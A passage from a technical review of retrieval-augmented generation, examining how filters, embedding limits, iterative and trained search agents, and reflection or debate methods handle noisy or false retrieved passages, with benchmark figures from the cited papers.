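A filter's errors also compound when a question needs several passages. The medium filter in the table above keeps 77% of useful passages, but it keeps both passages in a needed pair only 60% of the time, assuming independent errors. The results of Lu and colleagues fit this pattern, with an average gain of 19.6 points on the three sets of single-step questions and 8.1 points on the three multi-hop sets. This is weak evidence, though, because the baseline is doubtful and multi-hop questions also require more reasoning after filtering.

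In ReFilter's results, neither weighting tokens nor weighting whole passages is clearly better for multi-hop questions, which require combining facts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, weighting passages instead of tokens lowered the score on one such dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, from 29.5 to 24.9 but raised it on another, HotpotQA, from 20.4 to 23.0.

### One vector per passage

A filter can only work with what the search returns, and most vector retrievers compress each passage into a single list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long that list must be for a retriever to be able to return every possible set of $k$ passages from a collection of $n$. For each set, some query vector must score all its members above all other passages, by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. Query vectors for different sets must then lie at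 least $2\gamma$ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere. For vectors of $d$ numbers, this gives

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and ten million passages, vectors need at least 4,257 numbers each to make every possible set of 1,000 passages retrievable, while the longest vectors in research have about 4,096. But a RAG system typically returns about ten passages, and for sets of ten the minimum is 61.

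*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that vectors of length proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ can achieve the best gap possible at any length. That gap, $\gamma$, is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, or 0.016 for sets of 1,000. No vector length can therefore achieve a $\gamma$ of 0.1 for every such set, so a length of 4,257 would not solve the problem.

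Real retrievers fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what fictional people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with two correct descriptions. Leading retrievers struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 descriptions, their top 20 results still left out some correct ones. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 numbers per vector were enough for the small version. The retrievers' vectors had 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, so vector length can't be the main cause of their failure.

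Training is a more likely cause. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) shows that learning to turn questions into suitable vectors can be very difficult even when the passages' vectors would allow a good search. In its realistic tests, retrievers also often performed far below what their passage vectors could support. Better training might therefore help more than longer vectors, although training on similar examples barely helped in Weller and colleagues' experiments.

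Other methods have different weaknesses. BM25 was almost perfect on the original descriptions because the questions used the same words. When the researchers replaced those words with synonyms in the small version, its score fell by more than 89%, to below the scores of most of the vector retrievers. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 original descriptions together with all 1,000 questions and answered every question correctly. A strong model can make distinctions that a single vector misses, but having it read millions of passages for each question would be far too expensive.

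### Does judging relevance take three words at once?

Liu and colleagues argue that small models filter badly because relevance depends on too many words at once. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To recognise that "exhausted" is relevant, a model must connect it to the "Bob" it describes and to the "Bob" and "feel" in the question. In an earlier version of the argument, *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2024), Alice is exhausted and Bob is excited, so "exhausted" is noise even though the question about Bob is the same.

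A model's attention heads compare words in pairs, and several layers together can make larger comparisons. For example, one layer can update the vector for "exhausted" to encode that the word describes Bob, and a later layer can compare that vector with the question. But each vector holds limited information, and a long passage contains many connections that might matter.

To estimate how large a model must be, Liu and colleagues use a result about a problem called Match3 from *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023). Given a list of numbers, a model must determine for each one whether it and two others add up to a multiple of $M$. In the list 1, 2, 3, 5 with $M=10$, the answer is yes for 2, 3 and 5, which add up to 10, and no for 1. Attention can easily solve the version with pairs, but a single layer can't solve Match3 unless its size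 grows rapidly with the length of the list.

The proof imagines two people who each hold a list of $n$ zeros and ones and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. In the worst case they must exchange at least $n$ bits. A small attention layer that solved Match3 would let them do it with fewer, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues apply this to relevance by supposing that judging each token takes $b$ bits of information. A single layer with $h$ attention heads, each handling $m$ numbers with a precision of $p$ bits, then needs

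$$m\,p\,h\ \ge\ c\,\frac{n\,b}{\log\log n}$$

where $c$ is an unknown constant.

This bound probably doesn't limit the filters that people use. A small model might have 12 heads, each with 64 numbers of 16 bits, for a total of 12,288 bits on the left side of the bound. A 100-word passage and a question might total about 150 tokens. If $c$ is around 1, even one layer of that size would be large enough unless judging each token took more than 100 bits. The bound is more restrictive for long documents, but a reranker usually processes one short passage at a time.

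Real models also have many layers, and Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that a similar limit applies to them. Liu and colleagues present this limit as established in their main text, although they correctly call it a conjecture in their appendix. Two later papers confirm that Match3 itself is difficult. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) gives another proof for one layer. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) found that ordinary attention lagged behind methods that process three elements at once, even with more layers and training data.

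But Sanford and colleagues think language probably doesn't require solving anything like Match3, because words usually carry clues about which other words they belong with. They also prove that attention can efficiently solve versions of the puzzle with such clues, including one in which the matching elements are close together. "Bob is exhausted" seems to be one of these easier cases, because "Bob" is two words away from "exhausted".

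The argument also fits poorly with how retrievers work. A vector retriever encodes the passage before it receives the question, so it never compares their words directly, and BM25 doesn't use attention at all. Rerankers and evaluators do read the question and passage together, but Yan and colleagues' small evaluator judged search results better than ChatGPT did, which suggests that training can matter more than size.

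Liu and colleagues concede that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, should in theory be large enough to solve the problem, so the argument applies at most to small filters. It also concerns only relevance, so a model that solved the problem perfectly would still keep a passage that falsely reports that Bob is exhausted.

### Training the answering model to ignore noise

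Since small filters let noise through, Liu and colleagues turn to the model that writes the answer. Ideally, it would give no attention to irrelevant tokens and divide its attention among the relevant ones as it did before. Fine-tuning changes the attention scores by adding an update $u_j$ to the original score $a_j$ of each token. The token's share of attention is then

$$\frac{e^{a_j+u_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k+u_k}}$$

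If the update adds the same amount to every relevant token, their relative shares stay the same. If it adds different amounts, those shares shift. The researchers' theorem states that to keep each share within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the ideal, the updates for relevant tokens may differ by at most about

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 0.105, a narrow range. If two relevant tokens have 70% and 30% of the attention, and the first gets an update 0.105 larger than the second, its share rises to 72%. With a difference of 1, its share rises to 86%. The updates for noise tokens must be much lower than those for relevant tokens. Reducing a noise token's weight relative to a relevant token's by a factor of 100 requires a difference of 4.6. Fine-tuning therefore has to separate noise sharply from relevant tokens while treating all the relevant tokens almost equally.

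The published proof drops a term for the other relevant tokens, but a simpler argument also gives a narrow limit. If each share may change by at most 10%, the ratio between two shares can change by at most a factor of 1.1/0.9. The updates can then differ by at most $\ln(1.1/0.9)$, or about 0.20, which is roughly twice the published limit.

The theorem describes what fine-tuning must achieve but doesn't prove that fine-tuning can't achieve it. It also assumes the original division of attention is ideal, when a better one may exist. Liu and colleagues reply that a model of limited size does worse at both filtering and reasoning if it has to learn both. They acknowledge that some attention heads could filter while others reason, but argue that fine-tuning can't change an existing model that much without making it forget other things.

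Their remedy is to pass the update through a function that rises steeply near zero and then flattens:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\max(s\tanh x,\;x) & x\ge 0\\ \min(s\tanh x,\;x) & x<0\end{cases}$$

With $s=5$, updates of 2 and 3 for two relevant tokens become 4.82 and 4.98, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.16. An update of −0.5 for a noise token becomes −2.31, so the difference between it and the first relevant token's update grows from 2.5 to 7.1. Updates above about 5 stay the same, so the model can still strongly favour some relevant tokens.

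The researchers fine-tuned three models on five question sets and compared their function with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. The table shows the models' average scores when given the top five search results.

| Model | No fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with the new function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2% | 36.6% | 39.1% |
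| Mistral-7B | 31.5% | 44.1% | 45.7% |

The function helps all three models, but ordinary LoRA already achieves 84% to 89% of the total gain, so it is hard to argue that ordinary fine-tuning is badly suited to the task. Some of the gain from both LoRA and the new function may come from learning the style of the questions and answers rather than from ignoring noise. In a separate test with gold passages and three distracting ones, Llama's average rose from 50.2% to 72.0% with LoRA and to 74.2% with the function added.

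The 2024 version of the argument had stronger evidence against ordinary fine-tuning. On a sample of Natural Questions, with one gold passage and two distracting ones, LoRA lowered a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 53% to 50%. As a remedy, a small model summarised each document as a few extra vectors and placed them at the start of the prompt, so that a token could be compared with the summary and the question instead of with every other word in the document. This raised accuracy to 58%. The much better LoRA results in 2026 suggest that the earlier failure came from the particular models or training data rather than from a basic limit.

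The same research also supports putting the question before the documents, which requires no training. In most language models, each word can draw only on the words before it, so if the question comes last, the model processes every passage without reference to the question. On Natural Questions, moving the question to the front raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 46.7% to 52.4% and GPT-4o's from 56.3% to 61.2%. It helped in nearly every combination of six models and five question sets, although Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse on two of the sets.

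## Does searching repeatedly, or letting the model decide when to search, reduce the errors?

To find out where the director of *Titanic* was born, a system may need to identify James Cameron first and then search for him. Iterative retrieval alternates search and generation, using what the model has written so far to guide each search. Autonomous retrieval lets the model decide whether and when to search, and what to search for. Both can help with multi-hop questions like the one about *Titanic*. On simpler questions, they often do worse than a single search and sometimes worse than no search, partly because each new query depends on text the model wrote, which may be wrong.

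### How each method chooses its searches

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRCoT, which searches after every sentence of reasoning. The program first searches with the question. The model then writes one sentence, and the program uses it as the next query and adds the new passages to the old ones. The loop ends when the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps, and it collects at most 15 passages. The model then answers the question afresh from all the collected passages, which worked better than taking the answer from the reasoning written during the loop.

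*Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes ITER-RETGEN, in which the model drafts a complete answer from the first search results before searching again. The second search uses the question and the draft together. The model then writes its next answer from the new passages without seeing the old draft, so an error in the draft can survive only through the passages the draft helped retrieve, or because the model makes the same mistake again.

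*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes FLARE, a method that searches only when the model seems unsure. The model drafts its next sentence without retrieved text. If any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the program searches and the model rewrites the sentence. The researchers warn that a wrong draft makes a bad query. A sentence saying that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, for example, may fetch misleading passages. FLARE therefore removes the improbable words from the query, or turns them into a question such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Removing the words raised exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 48.8% to 51.0%.

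Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, also consider how much a word matters to the rest of the text. Each token $i$ gets the score

$$S_i=H_i\cdot a_i\cdot s_i$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at that point (high when many tokens seem possible), $a_i$ is the most attention that any later token pays to this one, and $s_i$ is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. When a score passes a threshold, the program searches with the earlier words that received most attention from that token, wherever they are in the text.

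Both triggers miss confident errors. If a model is evenly split between two names, the entropy is 0.69, and with an attention value of 0.5 the DRAGIN score is 0.35. If the model gives 99% of the probability to one wrong name and 1% to another, the entropy is about 0.06 and the score is about 0.03. A threshold between the two scores would start a search in the first case but not in the second, so the false name would stay in the answer.

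Auto-RAG uses the model's reasoning to decide on its queries. Hu and colleagues contrast it with FLARE and DRAGIN, which they think may neglect the needs of the whole question by focusing on individual tokens, but they didn't include Auto-RAG in their experiments. Planning may well produce better queries, but a model that assigns high confidence to a false claim is still unlikely to search for evidence about it.

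### One question with two different first steps

One question in MuSiQue is which castle is in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. GPT-3 reached the correct answer, Casa Loma, with IRCoT. A search for the album can lead to its performer, Jane Siberry. A search with the model's sentence about Siberry can then lead to her birthplace, Toronto, and a search with its sentence about Toronto can lead to the castle. A single search would have difficulty finding all three facts because neither Siberry nor Toronto appears in the question.

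Without documents, GPT-3 answered that the performer was the band The The, that The The was born in London, and that the castle was the Tower of London. If an iterative system began with the same first sentence, it would search next for The The and then for London. Every page it found could be accurate, and the model would still name the wrong castle. The model itself would have introduced this entity confusion, and a filter that compares each passage with its query wouldn't detect it.

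IRCoT reduces this risk by searching before the model writes anything. Khot and colleagues checked GPT-3's reasoning by hand on 40 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Compared with a single search, IRCoT cut the number of questions with a factual error in the reasoning by half on HotpotQA and by 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

A wrong draft can also lead to a right answer. Shao and colleagues give the example of a question about the seating capacity of the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team. The first search returned a passage about a different arena in Maine, and the draft gave that arena's capacity, 5,948. But the draft also correctly named the team's arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, so the second search found the right page and the right figure, 3,677. The mistake was in the last fact of the chain, so no later step depended on it. If the draft had named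 the wrong arena, the second search would probably have looked for that one.

Shao and colleagues reviewed 20 HotpotQA questions that ITER-RETGEN failed after two rounds. Five of the answers were actually correct, and two were wrong because of faulty reasoning, despite having all the evidence. The other 13 failures involved retrieval, and in ten of them a completely wrong first draft had misdirected the second search. The researchers also saw noisy passages from the first search spoil the first draft, so a bad passage can make the next search worse.

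The model's summaries can introduce errors too. DSP, an alternative to ITER-RETGEN, summarises the passages after each search and works from the summaries. Of ten questions that DSP got wrong and ITER-RETGEN got right, five had misleading summaries. In one summary, DSP described both Chris Menges and Aram Avakian as members of cinematographers' societies. According to the passages, only Menges was a member, and Avakian was an editor and director.

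### Four steps that are each 90% reliable

If each step in answering a question is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that every step is right is 81% for two steps, about 66% for four ($0.9^4$), and about 35% for ten.

Now suppose that the system checks each step before the next one, repairing a share $r$ of the wrong steps but spoiling a share $f$ of the right ones. With step accuracy $a$ and $n$ steps, the chance of a fully correct chain is

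$$P=\left[a(1-f)+(1-a)r\right]^n$$

A check that corrects half of the wrong steps and never spoils a right one raises the chance of getting all four steps right from 66% to 81%. If it also spoils 5% of the right steps, that chance falls back to 67%. Because right steps outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, the check helps only if it is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong step as to spoil a right one, which is a hard standard to meet if the check is another noisy search.

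If a system finds Jane Siberry only after searching for castles in London, it has to redo the searches for the birthplace and the castle. A loop that only adds passages may end up with evidence from both the old and new chains of searches, leaving the model to choose between them.

Real errors aren't independent, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each step is always right on the easy half of the questions and right 80% of the time on the hard half. Each step is still right 90% of the time on average, but all four steps succeed on 70% of questions, compared with 66% if errors were independent. On the hard half, all four succeed on only 41%.

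### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Shao and colleagues' figures also show how much amplification remains after a second search. They had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, reason through the questions closed-book and then with two rounds of ITER-RETGEN. The same model judged the answers. Their table groups the questions by whether the closed-book answer was right.

| Question set | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Overall accuracy |
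| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 12.0% | 54.4% | 50.0% → 71.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.0% → 58.1% |
| MuSiQue (two-step questions) | 33.1% | 30.7% | 28.6% → 41.0% |
| Bamboogle | 22.7% | 32.0% | 60.0% → 59.2% |

On Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions, the percentages imply that retrieval made 17 of the model's 75 right answers wrong and corrected 16 of its 50 wrong ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. On MuSiQue, retrieval made a third of the model's right answers wrong, but overall accuracy still rose because the model had few right answers to begin with.

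These figures compare two searches with none, so they don't show which search caused the harm. Overall accuracy was 1.6 to 5.7 points higher after two searches than after one on all four sets, and later searches added less. Lathkar's theory predicts that the first extra search will cause harm, but these results show no sign of that.

The second search improved the retrieved passages more than the answers. On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose passages contained the answer rose from 49.5% to 66.1%, while accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.2%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this share rose by 16 points and accuracy by less than three. Five further rounds raised the share by only about one point on each dataset. Accuracy may have risen less because the model could already answer some of the questions without the new passages, and it may have failed to use them for others.

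### The same methods in other researchers' hands

Hu and colleagues included three of these methods in their tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives exact match.

| Question set | Closed-book | One search | IRCoT | ITER-RETGEN | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 17.4% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 40.8% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA | 56.6% | 60.8% | 47.2% | 63.0% | 53.6% |
| PopQA | 19.2% | 37.6% | 27.0% | 39.6% | 21.6% |
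| 2WikiMultihopQA | 8.6% | 14.8% | 22.8% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| HotpotQA | 16.8% | 25.8% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 16.6% |
| StrategyQA | 63.2% | 62.6% | 53.6% | 62.0% | 42.8% |

ITER-RETGEN was slightly better than one search on five of the six sets. Its largest gain, 2.6 points on Natural Questions, is only 13 questions out of 500. Shao and colleagues found that the second search raised exact match by 4.9 points on HotpotQA and 1.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with smaller gains of 2.0 and 0.2 points.

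IRCoT gained 8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA but lost about 10 to 14 on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. On Natural Questions, F1 also fell, from 50.1 to 37.4, so the strictness of exact match doesn't explain the loss. Most questions in these three sets need only one fact, and the first search already looks for it. Further searches based on the model's reasoning are likely to add passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. On TriviaQA and StrategyQA, IRCoT scored more than 9 points below the closed-book model, so retrieval amplified errors on average as well as on individual questions.

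Khot and colleagues had reported much better results. With GPT-3, IRCoT raised F1 by 13.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 7.1 on HotpotQA compared with a single search. They tested only multi-hop questions, tuned the number of passages for each dataset, and wrote worked examples for the model. For 2WikiMultihopQA, they also searched only the dataset's own paragraphs, which were sure to contain the evidence and included far fewer competing passages than all of Wikipedia. This last difference doesn't apply to HotpotQA, where they searched the Wikipedia collection that comes with the dataset.

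Other attempts to reproduce IRCoT's gain on 2WikiMultihopQA failed. Jiang and colleagues built a version that scored 39.0%, compared with 39.4% for one search, although their version discarded the old passages at each step. *TRIO* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same toolkit, retriever and edition of Wikipedia as Hu and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B, IRCoT scored 12.7%, below the 16.4% for one search. Hu and colleagues had set the number of rounds to five to improve IRCoT's performance, which may explain some of the difference. IRCoT gained 8 points in one comparison and lost almost 4 in another, which suggests that the details of the loop matter about as much as the decision to search repeatedly.

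The gap is widest for FLARE. In its own paper, it scored 51.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA with text-davinci-003, compared with 39.4% for one search and 28.2% for no search. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, it scored 9.2%, barely above the 8.6% for no search. FLARE was also within 2.4 points of the no-search score on Natural Questions, PopQA and HotpotQA, so it may have seldom searched or gained little from searching.

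FLARE depends on the model giving low probabilities to things it doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings on development data for text-davinci-003, and found that searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well. If Llama-3.1-8B gives higher probabilities to its guesses, the same threshold would trigger far fewer searches. Jiang and colleagues designed FLARE for long answers, and found no significant gain on a dialogue task with replies of about 20 tokens. A formatting problem probably lowered the StrategyQA score too, because 42.8% is worse than random guessing on yes/no questions. Hu and colleagues' results may therefore underrate FLARE, though having to retune the trigger for every model is a weakness in a product.

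The original FLARE experiments are still the best evidence that choosing when to search can prevent amplification. On StrategyQA, searching once for every question lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy from 72.9% without retrieval to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE's accuracy on this dataset dropped when it searched for more than half of the sentences, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to noise from unnecessary retrieval.

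### Agents trained to search

Earlier methods of teaching a model to search relied on prompts or on examples to imitate. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) says that good examples are hard to produce in large numbers and that reinforcement learning can remove the need for them. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, use reinforcement learning to train a model to search while it reasons. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the program stops it, runs the search, inserts the results and lets it continue. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or runs out of steps. *ReSearch* (2025) uses a similar approach, also without examples of reasoning to copy.

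During training, the model attempts many questions and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. The updates ignore the retrieved tokens, so the model learns to reason and write queries without learning to imitate the passages.

In principle, the reward, like plain accuracy, gives the model no reason to abstain. A correct answer earns full marks whether or not the evidence supports it. If the training documents are nearly always accurate, the model also has little opportunity to learn how to handle a false one.

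Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 improved on RAG baselines by a relative average of 41% with Qwen2.5-7B and 20% with the 3B version. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, Search-R1 scored 43.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 41.2% on HotpotQA, while Llama-3.1-8B with a single search scored 16.4% and 31.0%. Search-R1's training on similar questions probably accounts for part of the difference. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, Search-R1 scored 56.8%, while ITER-RETGEN, which involves no training, scored 71.6%.

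Ren and colleagues' own system, TRIO, divides the work among three separately trained models that write queries, decide when to stop, and answer. The reward for a query is the change in the answer's F1 score after the new passages arrive:

$$R=F_1(\text{answer after the search})-F_1(\text{answer before it})$$

A search that turns a completely right answer into a completely wrong one receives a reward of −1, so the training penalises amplification directly. Search-R1's reward, by contrast, is the same whether the search made the answer wrong or it was already wrong.

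To train the model that decides when to stop searching, the researchers sampled 16 answers for each set of passages. They labelled the passages sufficient if all 16 answers were right and insufficient if all were wrong, and dropped the mixed cases. This labelling differs from the earlier definition of sufficient context because the answering model may answer correctly without relying on the passages, or may fail to use good evidence.

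TRIO's results suggest that stopping at the right time matters more than searching many times. When Ren and colleagues used the same number of search rounds for every question, from one to five, exact match on MuSiQue stayed between 15.3% and 15.9%. With the stopping model and a maximum of three rounds, it was 18.6%. On Bamboogle, exact match was 44.8% to 45.6% with fixed rounds and 49.6% with the stopping model, a difference of at least five questions. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, replacing the trained stopping model with an untrained one raised accuracy slightly, from 47.1% to 47.7%.

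### What happens when the results get noisy

Ren and colleagues also tested the systems after replacing one or three of the top five passages with passages that the retriever had ranked around 1,000th. The table gives exact match with zero, one and three passages replaced.

| Method | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 18.4% → 15.3% → 1.4% | 46.4% → 19.2% → 16.0% |
| TRIO-8B | 18.6% → 17.1% → 13.5% | 49.6% → 45.6% → 40.0% |
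| Hu and colleagues' debate method | 11.7% → 11.3% → 10.7% | 28.8% → 27.2% → 26.4% |
| ITER-RETGEN | 7.2% → 7.0% → 4.9% | 19.2% → 17.6% → 16.0% |
| IRCoT | 6.9% → 6.6% → 5.6% | 20.8% → 15.2% → 19.2% |

Search-R1 lost the most on both sets, but its 1.4% on MuSiQue may be an error. The paper gives the score as 0.0144 in both the table and the text, so any error probably arose before the paper was written. If the decimal point is misplaced, the true score is 14.4%, which would fit with the 15.3% Search-R1 scored with one replacement. Search-R1 would then have lost about 22% of its original MuSiQue score, less than the 27% that TRIO-8B lost.

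The Bamboogle result doesn't depend on that number. Search-R1's correct answers fell from 58 to 20 out of 125, far too large a drop for chance. Oddly, 34 of the 38 losses came with the first replaced passage, whereas one replacement lowered the score by only three points on MuSiQue. In other experiments, plainly irrelevant text has done much less harm. If the replacement removed the most useful passage, missing evidence could explain part of the drop, but the same would apply to the other systems. The test needs to be repeated before anyone concludes that reinforcement learning makes search agents fragile.

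The test also covers only irrelevant passages, not false ones. Ren and colleagues haven't tested TRIO on the live web, and they warn that errors may build up over long chains of searches.

It is therefore still unclear how well the research agents of late 2026 recover from a bad source. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, identify compounding hallucinations as a serious risk of autonomous loops, but don't measure how often they occur. Web search reduced errors on average in *HalluHard*, but the study didn't plant false pages. A direct test would put a false page among an agent's first results, leave accurate pages for later searches to find, and count how often the final answer is right. It would also need a closed-book baseline and a run with only accurate pages.

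## Can a model catch bad evidence by reflection, debate or voting?

A system can also check an answer before the user sees it. In reflection, a model judges the retrieved passages or its own draft, then revises the answer. In debate and voting, several copies of a model answer the question and the system settles on one answer. Corrective RAG also judges its search results, but before it writes an answer. Most of these methods raised average scores in their own tests. They work best when the check uses something that the first answer didn't, such as the model's memory.

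### Grading each sentence

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to grade its own text as it writes. The grades are extra words in the model's vocabulary, called reflection tokens, of four kinds:

- Retrieve: whether to search before writing the next sentence.
- Relevance: whether a passage is useful for the task.
- Support: whether the passage supports the new sentence fully, partly or not at all.
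- Usefulness: how well the sentence responds to the user, from 1 to 5.

When the model calls for a search, it reads each passage separately and writes one possible next sentence from each. It then scores each sentence as

$$\text{score}=p(\text{sentence})+s_{\text{relevance}}+s_{\text{support}}+0.5\,s_{\text{usefulness}}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the sentence, and each $s$ is the probability it gives to the best grade of that kind. The program keeps the two best versions of the text and continues from them.

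The support grade measures a sentence's agreement with the passage rather than its truth. Suppose one passage states outright that New York hosted the 2004 Olympics, and another indicates less directly that Athens did, by describing the opening ceremony there. With hypothetical grades of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8, the New York sentence gets 2.30 before adding $p$. With 0.90, 0.75 and 0.8, the Athens sentence gets 2.05. The false answer scores higher unless the model assigns the Athens sentence a probability more than 0.25 above that of the New York sentence.

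GPT-4 produced the original grades. A smaller critic model learned to imitate them and added grades to 150,000 training examples. The final model learned from these examples to write text and grades together. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of grade, so it presumably learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG answered 54.9% of obscure PopQA questions and 66.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The same Llama 2 model scored 48.7% and 57.3% when it was trained on the same examples without grades or passages and got passages only during the test. Some of Self-RAG's gain may therefore come from training with passages rather than from the grading. On PubHealth, a set of health claims, retrieval lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 70.1% to 54.7%, while Self-RAG reached 72.4%.

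### A summary for each candidate answer

*SURE* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs no training. The model reads the passages, suggests two possible answers, and writes a summary of the passages in support of each. It then judges whether each summary really supports its answer (1 point if so) and which summary is more informative. It compares the summaries in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever comes first. The method selects the answer with the most points.

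For example, one question is who developed microfinance in 1976, and the candidate answers are Muhammad Yunus and Grameen Bank. According to the first summary, Yunus began experimenting in 1976. The second summary dates the bank to 1983, so the model rejects the bank as an answer.

With ChatGPT and ten passages, SuRe raised the average exact match on four question sets from 26.6% to 31.2%. On WebQuestions, one of the four, ordinary retrieval had lowered the score from 25.0% to 19.6%, and SuRe brought it back to 25.1%. In a separate breakdown, most of the improvement came from checking whether a summary supports its answer, and comparing the summaries without that check added almost nothing. But both summaries draw on the same passages, so a false passage can easily produce a summary that passes that check.

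Later results for both methods were mixed. Hu and colleagues included them in their tests. The table gives exact match.

| Question set | One search | Self-RAG | SuRe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 44.0% | 34.8% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| PopQA | 37.6% | 22.0% | 41.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| HotpotQA | 25.8% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| StrategyQA | 62.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

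The scores in the last row are far below random guessing, so the scoring program probably didn't recognise the methods' answers as yes or no. The wording of answers also affects scores in other rows. On Natural Questions, SuRe had a slightly higher F1 score than one search (51.4 against 50.1), although its exact match was lower.

Self-RAG may also have been at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B as their base model, but Self-RAG needs specially trained weights. If they used the published Llama 2 version, which *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still used as a baseline, the table partly compares an older model with a newer one.

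### Memory as a second source

Self-RAG and SuRe mostly check an answer against the passages. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) checks the passages against the model's parametric knowledge. The model first writes a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. The program adds this to the retrieved passages and labels the source of each. The model then groups the passages that agree, sets aside irrelevant ones, writes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable answer.

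In one example, a model had to answer who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage and one web page wrongly named Zachary Levi. Four other pages named Jason Lee, and the model chose him. Agreement among pages helped here, but four copies of a false report could have led the model to a wrong answer.

The researchers tested Astute RAG on a mixture of general, medical and obscure questions, with ten Google results per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.5% closed-book, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG. On 19.2% of the questions, only one of the closed-book and ordinary-retrieval answers was right, and in 47.4% of those cases it was the closed-book one. Ordinary retrieval therefore changed about 9.1% of all answers from right to wrong and about 10.1% from wrong to right, a net gain of one point.

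Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 64.6%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts, which accounts for most of its gain. In another test with only unhelpful passages, ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 points below closed-book answering, and Astute RAG almost closed the gap.

### Debating the search and the answer

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Debate-Augmented RAG (DRAG), runs two debates between copies of one model. The first is about the search and starts with the user's question as the only query. A proponent argues that the queries and results are good enough, a challenger proposes changes or additions, and a judge decides between them. The debate ends when the queries stop changing or after three rounds. It seldom added queries, and the average number at the end was only 1.06 to 1.17.

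The second debate is about the answer. The proponent answers from the passages, and the challenger answers from memory alone. Each then reads the other's answer and may revise its own. After three rounds, a judge chooses between the two final answers. According to the paper's formula, the judge receives the question and the answers but not the passages, so it must rely on the arguments and its own memory.

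Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whom Fez marries in the sitcom *That '70s Show*. In one passage, he marries Laurie Forman to avoid deportation, and in another, he has a girlfriend called Nina. The proponent noted both facts but answered Nina. The challenger remembered a long relationship with Jackie Burkhart and gave her name. In the second round, the proponent cited the passage about the marriage to Laurie, and the challenger accepted it.

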